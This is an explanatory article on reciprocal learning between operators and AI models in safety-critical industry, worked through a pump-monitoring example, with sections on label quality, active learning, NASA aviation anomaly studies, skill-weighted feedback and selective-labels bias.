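# Reciprocal learning between operators and AI in safety-critical industry

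## What reciprocal learning between operators and AI means

In reciprocal learning between operators and AI, engineers retrain a model on people's judgements, and those same people get better at the task by working with the model. Researchers also call it reciprocal human-machine learning, or mutual learning. It is of most interest in safety-critical industry, meaning chemical plants, power-station control rooms, aircraft inspection and other work in which a missed fault can injure people. An AI system there may first sort a stream of data too large for anyone to watch, and an operator then judges or acts on its output. The operator can be a technician, controller, inspector, pilot or clinician.

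### The loop in a chemical plant

Suppose a chemical plant runs 200 pumps, each with a vibration sensor near its bearings. When the track inside a bearing begins to pit, every ball that rolls over the pit causes a small shock, and the shocks recur at a rate that depends on the bearing's geometry and the shaft's speed. A model processes the sensor readings and flags each pump whose bearing is probably failing. A flag is a signal that a case may be a fault, defect or hazard. A technician then listens to the pump and takes her own reading with a hand-held instrument. If she is still in doubt, she stops the pump and opens the bearing. She enters what she found in the maintenance record, and every few months engineers train a new version of the model on those entries to replace the old one.

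Her entry is a label, which is the answer that someone records for a case and that engineers use to train or test the model. A label can differ from the ground truth, which is what was actually true, whether or not anyone recorded it. For example, she may open a bearing while the pitting is still too fine to see and write "no fault", and six weeks later the bearing fails. Unless someone corrects the record, engineers will train the next version of the model on a wrong answer.

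Suppose also that in one month 10 of the 200 pumps have a bearing fault, and that the model flags 12 pumps, 8 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real faults, is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Its recall, the share of real faults that the model flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The plant can calculate precision from the technician's findings, to the extent that they are correct, but it can't calculate recall because nobody opened the 188 unflagged pumps. The two faults among them stay unknown until something breaks.

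Both the technician and the model could gain from a round like this. Suppose pump 14 shakes because vapour bubbles are collapsing in the liquid (cavitation), and its bearing is fine. The technician records this three times, and after retraining the model no longer flags the pattern. She may also notice that a faint high-frequency pattern in the flagged readings appears weeks before any noise she can hear, and later recognise it on a pump that has no sensor. Recognising it there is better evidence that she has learned, because it shows her unaided performance, meaning how well she does the task with the model switched off.

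Reciprocal learning can also go wrong in several ways. Drift is a change over time in the data, or in the relation between data and faults, that makes a trained model less accurate. It can happen when the plant changes to a thicker liquid or another make of bearing. The technician overrides the model when her decision departs from its output, for example when she leaves a flagged pump running or opens one that was not flagged. Over-reliance is the failure to override the model when she should. She might replace a sound bearing because of a false flag, or walk past a noisy pump because the model did not flag it. Deskilling is a gradual decline in unaided performance that results from regular use of the model. These problems can make one another worse. If the technician accepts false flags, she labels them as real faults, and the next version of the model trains on those errors.

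### Teaching the model, teaching the technician, and both

In most existing systems where people and models work on a task together, only one side learns from the other. *Reciprocal learning in human–machine collaboration* (Nixdorf, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, distinguishes two such one-way arrangements from reciprocal learning.

In human-in-the-loop learning, people teach a machine, and the variants differ in who controls the teaching. In active learning, the model selects what the technician labels, for example the ten pumps on which its output is least certain. In machine teaching, a person makes that selection, so a vibration specialist might choose and annotate the recordings. In interactive machine learning, the technician and the model share control, and the technician corrects the model's output. Under any of these, the model may improve a great deal while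 the technician learns nothing about the pumps.

In computer-in-the-loop learning, a machine teaches people. A training program could play a newcomer recordings of bearings that later failed, ask for a diagnosis, and then show the answer. The program itself need not change. Nixdorf and colleagues note that industrial versions are mostly assistance systems, such as digital guidance for assembly or maintenance.

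Reciprocal learning requires the same people and the same model to learn from each other on the same task. The review distinguishes it from "hybrid intelligence", a broader term for combining human and machine abilities to reach goals neither could reach alone. Hybrid intelligence only partly meets the review's learning requirement.

The term "human in the loop" can be confusing because other researchers use it to describe who makes the decision. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, reserve it for systems in which the AI decides and people correct it. They use "AI in the loop" for systems in which a person decides and the AI assists. The pump plant has AI in the loop by their definition, since the technician decides whether to stop the pump. It also has a human in the loop as Nixdorf and colleagues use the term, since her findings train the model.

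Natarajan and colleagues argue that precision, recall and similar scores suit a system that decides by itself, but that one supporting a person should be tested for its effect on that person's work and on the outcome. They put detecting known product defects in the first group and designing a quality-assurance strategy in the second. A reciprocal loop needs both kinds of test, because scores for the new version of the pump model don't show whether the technician has improved.

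### Where the idea comes from

The idea has two main lines of descent, one in factories and one in the sorting of text messages.

The research on factories begins at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna. In *Rethinking Human-Machine Learning in Industry 4.0*, Ansari, Erol and Sihn (2018) asked what happens to human learning when machines on the shop floor can also learn ("Industry 4.0" is the usual name for factories full of networked, data-driven equipment). They defined mutual learning as a two-way process within work on shared tasks that gives the participants new concepts, enriches the ones they have, or improves their skills. The two sides need not gain equally. Their scenarios came from the university's pilot factory. In one, workers tell self-driving transport vehicles about changes in the building's layout, while the vehicles map traffic and detect unexpected obstacles with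 laser sensors, and both sources of information improve the routes. In another, a worker teaches a robot arm a movement, and the robot analyzes the worker's own actions and finds a more efficient order of steps.

A companion paper on measurement, *AUTODIDACT* (Ansari, Hold and colleagues, 2018), appeared the same year. It proposed linking digital profiles of workers and machines so that a factory could identify what each had learned from their shared tasks. All of this was a research programme, and the scenarios illustrate what could happen in a factory. Nobody had yet shown that workers and machines improve each other in this way over months of production.

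The second line of research comes from information systems in Israel. *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Zagalsky, Te'eni and colleagues, 2021) sets out a design for text classification, and *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (Te'eni and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory further. The researchers started from the view that keeping people involved can limit a model's bias and its loss of accuracy over time, and can let people keep learning from what the model finds, but that no detailed theory explained how to achieve both. In their system, Fusion, experts and models classify messages from online forums on drug trafficking and hacker attacks. In each cycle, expert and model exchange feedback on the classifications, and each then adjusts its own representation of the subject. The expert's representation includes the keywords that mark a message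 as relevant. Finally, the team ran two experiments that tracked both expert and model over eight cycles.

Both lines borrowed from how people teach each other. According to Nixdorf and colleagues, the Vienna group modelled its process on reciprocal teaching, a classroom method in which pupils take turns as the teacher. The Israeli group drew on educational researcher Ton Jörg's theory of learning in pairs. Schwartz, Te'Eni and Yahav (2023), in *Reciprocal Human Machine Learning (RHML)*, add Havruta, the Jewish tradition in which two partners study a text together and challenge each other's reading. They propose the phrase "human-in-the-learning-loop" for a system in which both parties learn over time.

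The analogy is helpful up to a point. Two partners studying a text can each change their mind within a minute. In the pump plant, the technician may learn something on any working day, but the model does not change until the engineers retrain it. She could spend months correcting the same error before her corrections affect the flags she sees.

### Four principles, and what the review found

By 2022 the concept had a name and several descriptions. In *Reciprocal Learning in Production and Logistics*, however, Nixdorf, Zhang and colleagues (2022) still called it "rather ambiguous" and wrote that nobody had explored how far industry could put it into practice. Their later, larger review defines it by four principles.

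The system must contain both human and machine agents. They must exchange information, including feedback for improvement, and work on a shared task with at least partly shared goals. Both must learn about the task or its context in a way that improves their performance on it.

The pump loop meets the first three principles almost automatically. The model sends flags to the technician, the technician sends findings back, and both help detect failing bearings. A real plant may fall short on the fourth, because retraining and daily work give the model and the technician opportunities to improve but don't guarantee that either will. The review uses an old psychological definition of human learning, a permanent change in behaviour that results from experience. By that definition, a technician who finds more faults only while the flags are on her screen has not learned.

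The fourth principle also excludes learning only how to deal with one's partner. Suppose the technician learns which colour on the display stands for high confidence and how to word her findings so that the software accepts them, while engineers adjust the system so that flags arrive at the start of her shift. The work runs more smoothly, but neither she nor the model is any better at telling a failing bearing from a sound one. Nixdorf and colleagues exclude such cases because their definition ties reciprocal learning to performance on the joint task. Knowledge of the partner is still useful, since a technician who knows when the model tends to err is less likely to accept its mistakes. The two kinds of learning can also overlap. If she learns that the model gives false flags on pumps with cavitation, and learns to recognise cavitation in the process, she has learned about both the model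 and the pumps.

The reviewers found 72 publications that met this standard. Their database search returned 118,543 hits, which several filters reduced to 6,322 publications. Of these, 56 met all six of the reviewers' criteria, and a search through references and citations added 16. Of the 72, 35 were conceptual and 37 presented use cases or illustrative examples. Only 14 came from production and 2 from logistics.

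The figure of 37 is not a count of working systems, because an illustrative example is not a trial. Nixdorf and colleagues also applied the fourth principle only in part when screening publications. They checked whether the human and the machine learned, but not whether they learned about the task. They acknowledge that some of the 72 therefore fall outside their definition, including studies in which a person and a robot learn only to adapt to each other. The screening may also have excluded relevant papers, because one filter kept a publication only if the word "human" made up more than 1% of its title and abstract. A paper that used "operator" or "inspector" throughout could have failed that test. The follow-up search through references will have recovered some of these papers, but the number is unknown.

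The reviewers identified four recurring patterns in the use cases. In the "exploitative" pattern, one side is the expert and teaches the other. The reviewers' industrial example is maintenance, where a system builds up documentation from experts and successful repairs, then teaches from it. In the "contradictory" pattern, a person and a machine do the same task in parallel, and their disagreements prompt both to reconsider. The reviewers suggest this pattern for visual inspection of parts. In the "crowd-based" pattern, a system merges several people's solutions and returns the result to them. In the "collaborative" pattern, learning happens during joint work, which is often physical, as when a person and a robot assemble something.

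The pump plant could follow more than one of these patterns, depending on a small change in procedure. If the technician sees the flag before she examines the pump, she is checking the model's answer. If she records her own diagnosis before seeing the flag, the plant follows the contradictory pattern, and either she or the model may learn from each disagreement. The second procedure takes more of her time. The review describes these industrial uses as potential applications, and its framework as still conceptual and in need of empirical studies.

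### Why a learning loop is not oversight

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to treating the technician's place in the loop as a safeguard in itself. They argue that companies and writers use "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safe without explaining what the human can do, much as "greenwashing" makes products sound environmentally friendly.

Wilson and colleagues distinguish between control loops, information loops and learning loops. In a control loop, a sensor reports the state of a machine, a controller decides what to do, and an instruction goes back to the machine and changes what it does. A person in this loop can intervene while the process is running. A person in an information loop is only kept informed, as when a colleague copies them in on a message, and normally isn't expected to act. In a learning loop, feedback returns to the model and improves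 it, but the system making today's decisions is using what it learned earlier. Wilson and colleagues accept that this is a true loop, but they class it as an extension of training and write that "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight".

On Monday the bearing of pump 31 is failing, but the model does not flag it, so the technician has no reason to check the pump. On Thursday the bearing seizes, the shaft seal breaks and solvent leaks onto the floor. She carefully records the failure, the engineers add it to the training data, and the version they release in spring flags the same pattern. The learning loop worked perfectly but did not prevent the leak. Safeguards that can act before harm occurs might have prevented it, such as a fixed vibration alarm independent of the model, or inspection rounds that included unflagged pumps, combined with the authority to stop a pump on suspicion.

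Wilson and colleagues go further and claim that interactive learning systems are far from deployment in consequential settings. They offer no survey to support this, but the objection does not depend on it. The objection is stronger for a plant that does retrain its model on operators' findings, because its managers can point to a working loop when someone asks about oversight.

The most direct reply is a paper from Tel Aviv University, *What it takes to control AI by design* (2026), which describes a human-AI system with two modes. Reciprocal learning belongs to an adaptive mode, in which people and the model adjust to new conditions, and oversight belongs to a stable mode. Each mode needs its own feedback and control. The paper therefore concedes the main point, since oversight has to be built separately. But it still argues for reciprocal learning, because people can control a changing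 model only if they keep learning alongside it.

That seems right, but the demonstration concerns text classification, and the two modes may be harder to separate in a plant. There, the same technician, on the same visit, provides training data for the next version and is the last check on the current version's flag. Her override of a false flag may improve the model when it is retrained in spring. It protects production today only if she has time to examine the pump and the authority to act on what she finds, and retraining the model does not give her either.

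## How operators' judgements become training data

A technician's judgement reaches the engineers as a record in a computer system, such as a click, a corrected entry or a repair order. Someone has to decide what the record means before it can be used as a training label. If they misread it, the label will be wrong even when the technician's judgement was correct.

### What each signal reveals

| Signal | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
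|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | She did not object to the flag | Whether she examined the pump |
| Dismissal | She took no action on the flag | Whether it was false, she knew already, or she had no time |
| Correction, such as "cavitation" for "bearing fault" | Which answer she thinks is right | Whether she is right |
| Override with a reason | Why she says she departed from the model | Whether she chose the reason with care or took the first on the menu |
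| Work order | Somebody thought the repair worth its cost | Whether the old bearing was bad, unless the fitter inspected it |
| Silence | Nobody entered anything | Whether anybody looked |

Dismissals are easy to misread. Suppose the technician dismisses ten flags in a month. Four were false alarms, three concerned bearings she had already booked for repair, and three she never found time to check. If the engineers label all ten "no fault", three labels are wrong and three are guesses. The next version of the model will then be less likely to flag a pattern that she had recognised as a failing bearing. A menu with the choices "false", "known" and "not checked" would prevent most of these errors and add only one click.

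*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from medicine that distinguishes five reasons for an override. Its example is a program that recommends a heart-failure drug to primary-care clinicians. A clinician may know something that the patient's record lacks, such as that the patient has stopped taking his tablets. She may have the same facts as the program and disagree, perhaps because the patient's potassium is too high. She may agree but have no time during the visit. The clinic may require a cardiologist's approval. Or the clinician may never have started anyone on the drug, and refer the patient to a cardiologist to be safe.

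Only disagreement over the same facts should directly change how the program ranks treatments. If the program lacked information, engineers should add it as an input. If a clinic rule led to the override, they should add the rule to the program's description of the clinic. They should leave out overrides that came from lack of time. The inexperienced clinician's override is evidence about the support she needs, but only weak evidence about the drug. Clinicians rarely record why they overrode the program, so Singh and colleagues propose inferring the reason from the clinician's past overrides, what the clinician did instead, and how coworkers treated similar patients. The framework is a proposal from one company, Altitude, which based it on a single deployment and has yet to publish tests of its predictions.

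### From feedback to a changed model

A model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters. For each labelled case, a formula called the loss gives a penalty that grows with the gap between the model's output and the label, and training looks for the parameters with the smallest total penalty:

θ̂ = the θ in Θ that minimises Σ L(x, y; θ)

Here x is a sensor reading, y its label, L the loss, θ one setting of the parameters and Θ the range of settings that the engineers allow. The sum runs over all cases in the dataset. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to sort the possible responses to feedback by whether engineers change the dataset, the loss or the range of possible models.

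Engineers can add a label on one pump directly to the dataset, but general knowledge takes more work to use. Suppose the technician explains that shaking combined with low pressure at the inlet usually means cavitation. The engineers could add recordings of cavitating pumps with healthy bearings, or add a penalty to the loss whenever the model raises the fault probability for such a pump. If the model had never received inlet pressure, they could also add it as an input. Without it, no number of extra labels could have taught the model the distinction properly. Chen and colleagues found that research on these methods rarely involves experts without a technical background in machine learning, and that turning these experts' advice into a precise change remains an open problem.

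### Active learning

The technician has time to open only a few bearings, so it matters which ones. In active learning, the software scores every unlabelled case by how useful its label would be. It sends the highest-scoring cases to a person to label, adds the labels to the dataset, retrains the model and scores the remaining cases again. The cycle stops when the labelling budget runs out or the model stops improving.

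The commonest kind of score measures the model's uncertainty. One such measure is entropy, which Memarzadeh, Matthews and colleagues, in *Novel Active Learning Framework for Anomaly Detection in Aviation*, define over the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that the model assigns to the possible answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With logarithms to base 2 and two possible answers, H runs from 0, when the model puts all its probability on one answer, to 1, when it splits the probability evenly. A simpler measure is the margin, which is the gap between the two highest probabilities. A small margin means high uncertainty. An example with three pumps shows how both measures work.

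| Pump | Probability of a bearing fault | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 52 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 118 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.96 |

The technician goes to pump 52 under either measure. The two measures always rank cases in the same order when there are only two possible answers, but they can differ when there are three. For example, a case with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a margin of zero, so the margin rule selects it before a case with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, even though the second case has higher entropy.

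Now suppose pump 118's bearing is failing. This pump turns slowly, its faults produce only faint shocks, and the training data contained no slow pump with a bad bearing. The model therefore treats the reading as an ordinary one from a healthy pump. Uncertainty sampling puts pump 118 last in the queue, because the same parameters that produce the wrong answer also produce the low uncertainty score. Labels for borderline pumps may never change this, so pump 118 can stay last round after round.

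Memarzadeh and colleagues also tested a subtler score, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). The software runs the model many times with random parts of the network switched off and looks for cases where the runs give confident but conflicting predictions. If half the runs give a fault probability of 0.95 and half give 0.05, the average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1, while each single run has an entropy of only 0.29. The BALD score is the difference, 0.71. If every run gives 0.5, the reading itself is ambiguous, but the runs don't differ, so the score is zero. BALD could catch pump 118 if some of the runs rated it as failing, but not if they all gave it a fault probability of 0.02.

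Another approach is to have experts check the cases that the model rates most highly. *AnomalyMatch* (2025) describes a system for finding rare objects in astronomical images, in which experts verify high-confidence anomalies and correct the false ones. This exposes confident false flags, but experts would still miss a fault that the model scores at 0.02, as they would if they checked only cases with mid-range scores. To find it, someone has to examine cases that the model did not select, such as a random audit sample.

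### NASA's work on unusual landings

In *Active Learning with Rationales for Identifying Operationally Significant Anomalies in Aviation*, Sharma, Das and colleagues (2016) began with about 2,400 flights into Denver in August 2014. An existing program compared the last 30 nautical miles of each flight, including its path, altitude and distance from other aircraft, and flagged 153 flights as statistically unusual. The program used no labels, so it could not separate a dangerous approach from a merely odd one. Two experts judged all 153 flights independently, then settled their differences by reviewing each other's labels and reasons. They marked 26 as operationally significant, meaning they raised a safety concern, which gave the program a precision of 17%. The review took about 33 hours, or 13 minutes a flight, spread over several weeks because the experts had little time.

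The researchers wanted a classifier that would separate the 26 from the rest, and they used the experts' reasons as well as their labels. Three reasons covered most of the significant flights:

- Loss of separation: another aircraft was within 3 miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, and was neither approaching a parallel runway nor part of the same flow of traffic.
- Large overshoot: the aircraft flew too far past a set point on its landing path. The researchers could set the threshold from flights that the experts had already marked for this reason.
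- Unusual flight path: this was more of an impression, so the researchers averaged all the paths to each runway and measured how far a flight strayed from the average over its last ten recorded points.

Each reason became a new input to the classifier, with 100 times the weight of an original input. The researchers used no reasons for the harmless flights. Experts found it hard to explain why a flight was not anomalous, and offered remarks such as "speed not a factor".

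The test reused labels that the experts had already given. The classifier started with one significant flight and one harmless one. The software then repeatedly picked the flight with the highest predicted chance of being significant, looked up its label and retrained the classifier, until it had used 45 labels. Sharma and colleagues preferred this rule to uncertainty sampling because significant flights were rare and the classifier needed examples of them. They ran the procedure 20 times, training on half the flights and testing on the other half. Their main score was the share of significant flights among the five that the classifier ranked highest.

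The classifier needed 32 labelled flights to reach a score of 0.8 without the reasons and 8 with them. With reasons, it reached a perfect 1.0 after 29 flights. When the software instead took flights in the order the original program ranked them and used no reasons, the score was 0.57.

A perfect score required only that the top five flights be significant. Each test half contained about 13 significant flights, so about eight could still rank lower. The researchers also chose the weight of 100 after comparing four weights on these same flights, which probably favours their method. The saving in labour is a projection, because the experts had reviewed everything. Scores levelled off after about 35 labels, and stopping there would have cut the 33 hours to less than a third.

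Two further months of Denver flights were a harder test. In July 2014 the experts had marked 24 of 149 flights as significant, and by the reported percentage gains the classifier raised the top-five score from 0.40 to 0.46. In July 2015, with 84 of 257 significant, it raised the score from 0.20 to 0.30. Five flights picked at random from the 2015 set would have scored about the same, since 33% of them were significant, and this weakens Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier generalises well. The 2015 result for the top ten was better, at 0.42 against 0.20 for the original program. The case is good evidence that a reason can be as useful for training as several labels, but much weaker evidence that the resulting classifier stays useful a year later. It also covers only the classifier's learning, because nobody measured whether the experts became better judges of flights.

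Memarzadeh and colleagues later used far more data, 30,522 recordings of airliners on approach, each 160 seconds long with 19 variables. Two thirds were normal, and the rest showed a wrong speed, a wrong descent path or late extension of the flaps. Their system, SALAD, also learns from unlabelled recordings by grouping them with similar labelled ones. They report that it performed reliably with labels for only 1% of the data, a few hundred recordings, and had some success in finding kinds of anomaly not yet covered by the labels.

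### When experts disagree

Both NASA projects had to allow for experts labelling the same flight differently. Sharma and colleagues used adjudication, in which the experts discuss or review a conflict until one label remains. The later software, described in *Ask-the-Expert* (Oza, Das and Matthews, 2019), settles conflicts by majority vote or sends them to an investigator. Either way, the classifier receives a single label, and the information that the case was difficult is lost unless someone also stores the original judgements.

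Repeated labelling helps most when people make independent mistakes. If three technicians each judge 80% of readings correctly, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right on about 90%. If all three learned from the same supervisor and make mistakes on the same readings, the majority is still right on only 80%, so the two extra labels don't improve accuracy.

Before combining judgements, a plant can measure how far people agree. Simple percentages mislead when faults are rare. Suppose two technicians judge 100 readings. Both find a fault in 10, both find none in 80, and they split on the other 10, five each way. They agree on 90%, but they would often agree by chance, because each answers "no fault" 85% of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

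kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.15² + 0.85², or 0.745, so kappa is 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The technicians agreed on only 10 of the 20 readings that at least one of them called faulty. If kappa is low, the engineers should clarify what counts as a fault before they collect more labels. Labels can still be wrong when kappa is high, since two people can make the same error.

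### Weighting judgements by skill

One refinement is to give better judges more influence. *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) describes a fraud-detection system, which is not safety-critical, in which analysts choose reasons from a fixed list. The model learns only from analysts who meet a minimum accuracy. Singh and colleagues propose a sliding scale instead of a cut-off. They estimate each clinician's skill κ in a given area, from 0 to 1, and weight her judgements by β₀ + β₁κ, where β₀ is the minimum weight every clinician receives and β₁ sets how much skill adds.

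They designed the scale to prevent what they call suppression bias. Suppose 50 clinicians see a correct but difficult recommendation. The 35 with little experience override it because they don't trust themselves to carry it out, and the 15 experienced ones accept it. A model that counts everyone equally learns from this 35 to 15 vote to stop recommending the right treatment. If the inexperienced clinicians have a skill of 0.2 and the experienced ones 0.9, with β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1, each inexperienced clinician counts for 0.3 and each experienced one for 1.0. In a simple weighted vote, the recommendation then survives by 15 to 10.5. This outcome depends on the settings, and with β₀ = 0.5 the recommendation would lose by 24.5 to 21.

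The same weights can also override a correct majority. Suppose that 15 senior technicians learned years ago to regard a hum as harmless, and that 35 juniors rightly report it as an early bearing fault. The juniors would win an equally weighted vote by 35 to 15, but with skill weights the seniors win by 15 to 10.5, and the model learns to ignore the hum. Singh and colleagues call this amplification bias, and acknowledge that their method does nothing to prevent it.

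Singh and colleagues' way of estimating skill adds to the danger, because a clinician scores highly when the current model predicts her decisions well. Someone who keeps correcting a real error in the model may therefore get a low score, which reduces the weight of her corrections. They recognise this circularity and propose checking the trained model against patients' outcomes, which it did not learn from. In a plant, the model could be checked against the condition of bearings that fitters have opened and inspected. These inspections would also measure each technician's skill better than her agreement with the model does.

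Routine acceptance is a separate problem. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought, and argue that her acceptances are nearly uninformative. At the pump plant, for example, 8 of the model's 12 flags were correct. A careful technician might confirm 95% of the real faults and 20% of the false flags, which would raise the share of real faults among confirmed flags from 67% to 90%. A technician who confirms 95% of all flags, real or false, leaves that share at 67%. Recording her confirmations as new labels enlarges the dataset and makes the model's existing errors look better supported. A high acceptance rate alone does not identify such a technician, because a careful one would also accept most flags from an excellent model. To tell the difference, the engineers have to compare what she accepted with what later inspections found.

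### What feedback costs the operator

Useful labels take time from the people best able to give them, as with the 33 hours of flight review. Singh and colleagues think even ten seconds of form-filling is too much for a clinician who handles dozens of recommendations an hour, and advise one or two clicks. That limit makes it harder to collect the detailed reasons that helped NASA's classifier.

Giving feedback may also change how people see the system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 online workers three rounds of 30 images in which a program had supposedly marked human faces. All participants judged whether the marks were right. In three of the six conditions, they were also asked to correct the marks and told that the program would learn from their corrections during a 45-second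 pause between rounds. The researchers had actually prepared every mark in advance. Depending on the condition, the marks' accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%, but every participant saw 18 errors across the three rounds.

People who corrected the program rated it as less accurate and trusted it less, whether or not it improved. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people who saw it improve after their corrections to trust it more. Both effects were modest, with the feedback condition accounting for roughly 4% of the variation in estimated accuracy and 5% of the variation in trust. The researchers suggest that people remember an error better after working to fix it, and may also resent the effort.

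Participants spent about 14 minutes on a task with no consequences and had to give feedback on every image, so the result may not apply to a technician who has worked with a model for a year. The study also measured trust by questionnaire rather than by behaviour. Lower trust could help an operator who follows the model too readily, though Honeycutt and colleagues describe how train operators distrusted their alarms, switched them off and had more accidents.

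Among the participants who gave corrections, those who saw accuracy rise were more convinced that the program had used their corrections properly than those who saw accuracy stay constant. A technician at a plant that retrains only every few months is in the position of the second group, because she sees no effect from her corrections until the next retraining. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a record that could help her. For each piece of feedback, engineers note why they asked for it, who gave it, which changes they considered, which they made, and how the model's scores changed. She could then look up whether her three reports of cavitation had led to a change, and the engineers could trace a new error back to the labels that caused it.

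## Cases on which the model gets no feedback

Technicians at the pump plant mostly examine flagged pumps, so the model seldom gets a label for a fault it missed. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for labels that exist only for cases that an earlier decision led someone to examine.

Feedback can also be missing when a technician acts on a flag. If the technician replaces a failing bearing in time, the failure never happens, and the record can look the same as that of a false alarm. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), an analysis of the data produced by people's decisions, distinguishes this problem, which it calls intervention effects, from selective labels, where the cases people passed over have no recorded outcome. With intervention effects, people see only the outcome that followed their own decision.

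### A year at the pump plant

The plant's 200 pumps run for 50 weeks a year, which makes 10,000 pump-weeks. We treat each pump-week as a separate case and assume that 100 contain a developing bearing fault. The model flags 300 pump-weeks, and 70 of those flags are correct.

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,670 | 9,700 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

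Precision is 70 out of 300, or 23.3%, and recall is 70 out of 100, or 70%. But the technicians' log contains only the flagged row, with 70 faults and no misses, so anyone who calculated recall from it would get 100%. The log would also make a less sensitive model look better. If the engineers raised the threshold until the model flagged only 150 pump-weeks, 55 of them correctly, precision would rise to 36.7%, but misses, which the log leaves out, would rise from 30 to 45.

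Now suppose technicians replace all 70 failing bearings but throw 20 of the old ones away without examining them. The pumps then run normally, so the engineers record those 20 flags as "no fault". Apparent precision falls to 50 out of 300, or 16.7%, although the model has not changed.

The 20 wrong labels do more harm in training, where they turn 29% of the real faults into examples of healthy pumps. If the errors are spread evenly, readings that indicate a real fault 60% of the time will be labelled as faults only 43% of the time. A model that flags readings when the chance of a fault is at least 50% will stop flagging these after retraining. The errors may not be spread evenly, though. The earlier a technician replaces a bearing, the less damage there is to notice, so the model's earliest and most useful warnings are probably the ones most often recorded as false.

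This way of labelling also appears in published work on real machines. In *A two-level machine learning framework for predictive maintenance*, Hamaide, Joassin and colleagues (2022) studied a rotating part of a particle accelerator. They had 39 histories running from installation to replacement, of which 11 ended in failure and 28 in preventive replacement. For their classifiers, they labelled the whole life of every preventively replaced machine "non-faulty", and in testing they counted any alarm on such a machine as a false positive. This rule does no harm if the replaced machine was sound, but it counts a correct alarm as an error if the machine was a week from failure.

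### The same gap in courts and clinics

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave selective labels their name and uses bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases him, and the judge may have noticed things that are not in the file. The released defendants are therefore not a random sample. Lakkaraju and colleagues use lenient judges' releases to learn the outcomes for some defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed. A plant could learn something similar from a technician who opens more pumps than her colleagues, but even she won't open a pump that nobody has reason to suspect.

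Most of the research comes from outside industry. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists healthcare, policing, financial auditing and wildlife conservation among the fields with selective labels. The list includes no factory or plant, but it is not presented as complete.

Medical statisticians had described the problem decades earlier and called it verification bias. Doctors mainly send patients who look ill for a definitive test, so a study of only tested patients overlooks most of the illness that the first examination missed. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trace the literature back to papers from 1978 and 1983, and show that a model trained on such data can miss cases and even learn to rank them backwards.

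They trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients whom doctors had sent for catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The models predicted who would then receive a stent or bypass. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting major cardiac events within 30 days, so patients with higher ratings tended to be safer.

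Part of that drop could reflect the change of outcome, which was needed because untested patients have no diagnosis to compare with. A further experiment makes it less likely that this change explains the whole drop. Models trained on kinds of heart attack that show clearly on an ECG scored 0.680 to 0.709, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

An example with pumps shows how the reversal happens. Suppose the label is "any fault found on opening", and some pumps have a worn seal, which the vibration sensor cannot detect but which sometimes leaks visibly. Of 1,000 pumps with quiet readings, 20 have a worn seal. Technicians open 12 of these because they see a leak, and 29 of the other 980 for unrelated reasons. Of the 41 quiet pumps they open, 29% are faulty, compared with less than 1% of the 959 they leave closed. They also open nearly every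 pump with a rough reading, and find a fault in 22%. A model trained on the opened pumps will therefore learn that a quiet reading is more likely to mean a fault than a rough one. Schubert and colleagues conclude that developers should train on faults that the model's input can reveal, and should also test the model on the untested population.

### Estimating the misses

The most direct way to learn about unflagged pumps is to open some of them. An audit sample is a set of cases chosen at random for full examination, regardless of the model's output. Suppose the plant selects 970 of the 9,700 unflagged pump-weeks, or about 19 pumps a week, and technicians find 3 faults. Each unflagged pump-week had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so each fault found represents 10. The plant therefore estimates 3 × 10 = 30 misses and a recall of 70 / (70 + 30), or 70%.

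The general formula also covers samples in which some cases have a higher chance of selection than others:

estimated misses = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum runs over the audited cases, where yᵢ is 1 if case i has a fault and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the plant would select that case. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Engineers can use the same weights in training by multiplying each case's loss by 1/πᵢ, so that an audited miss counts as ten cases instead of one.

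A correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 for diagnostic testing gives the same answer here. It applies the proportion of diseased patients among those verified to similar unverified patients, as *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* explains in a study of breast-cancer diagnosis. At the plant, applying the rate of 3 in 970 to the 8,730 unexamined pump-weeks gives 27 faults, and adding the 3 that the technicians found brings the total to 30.

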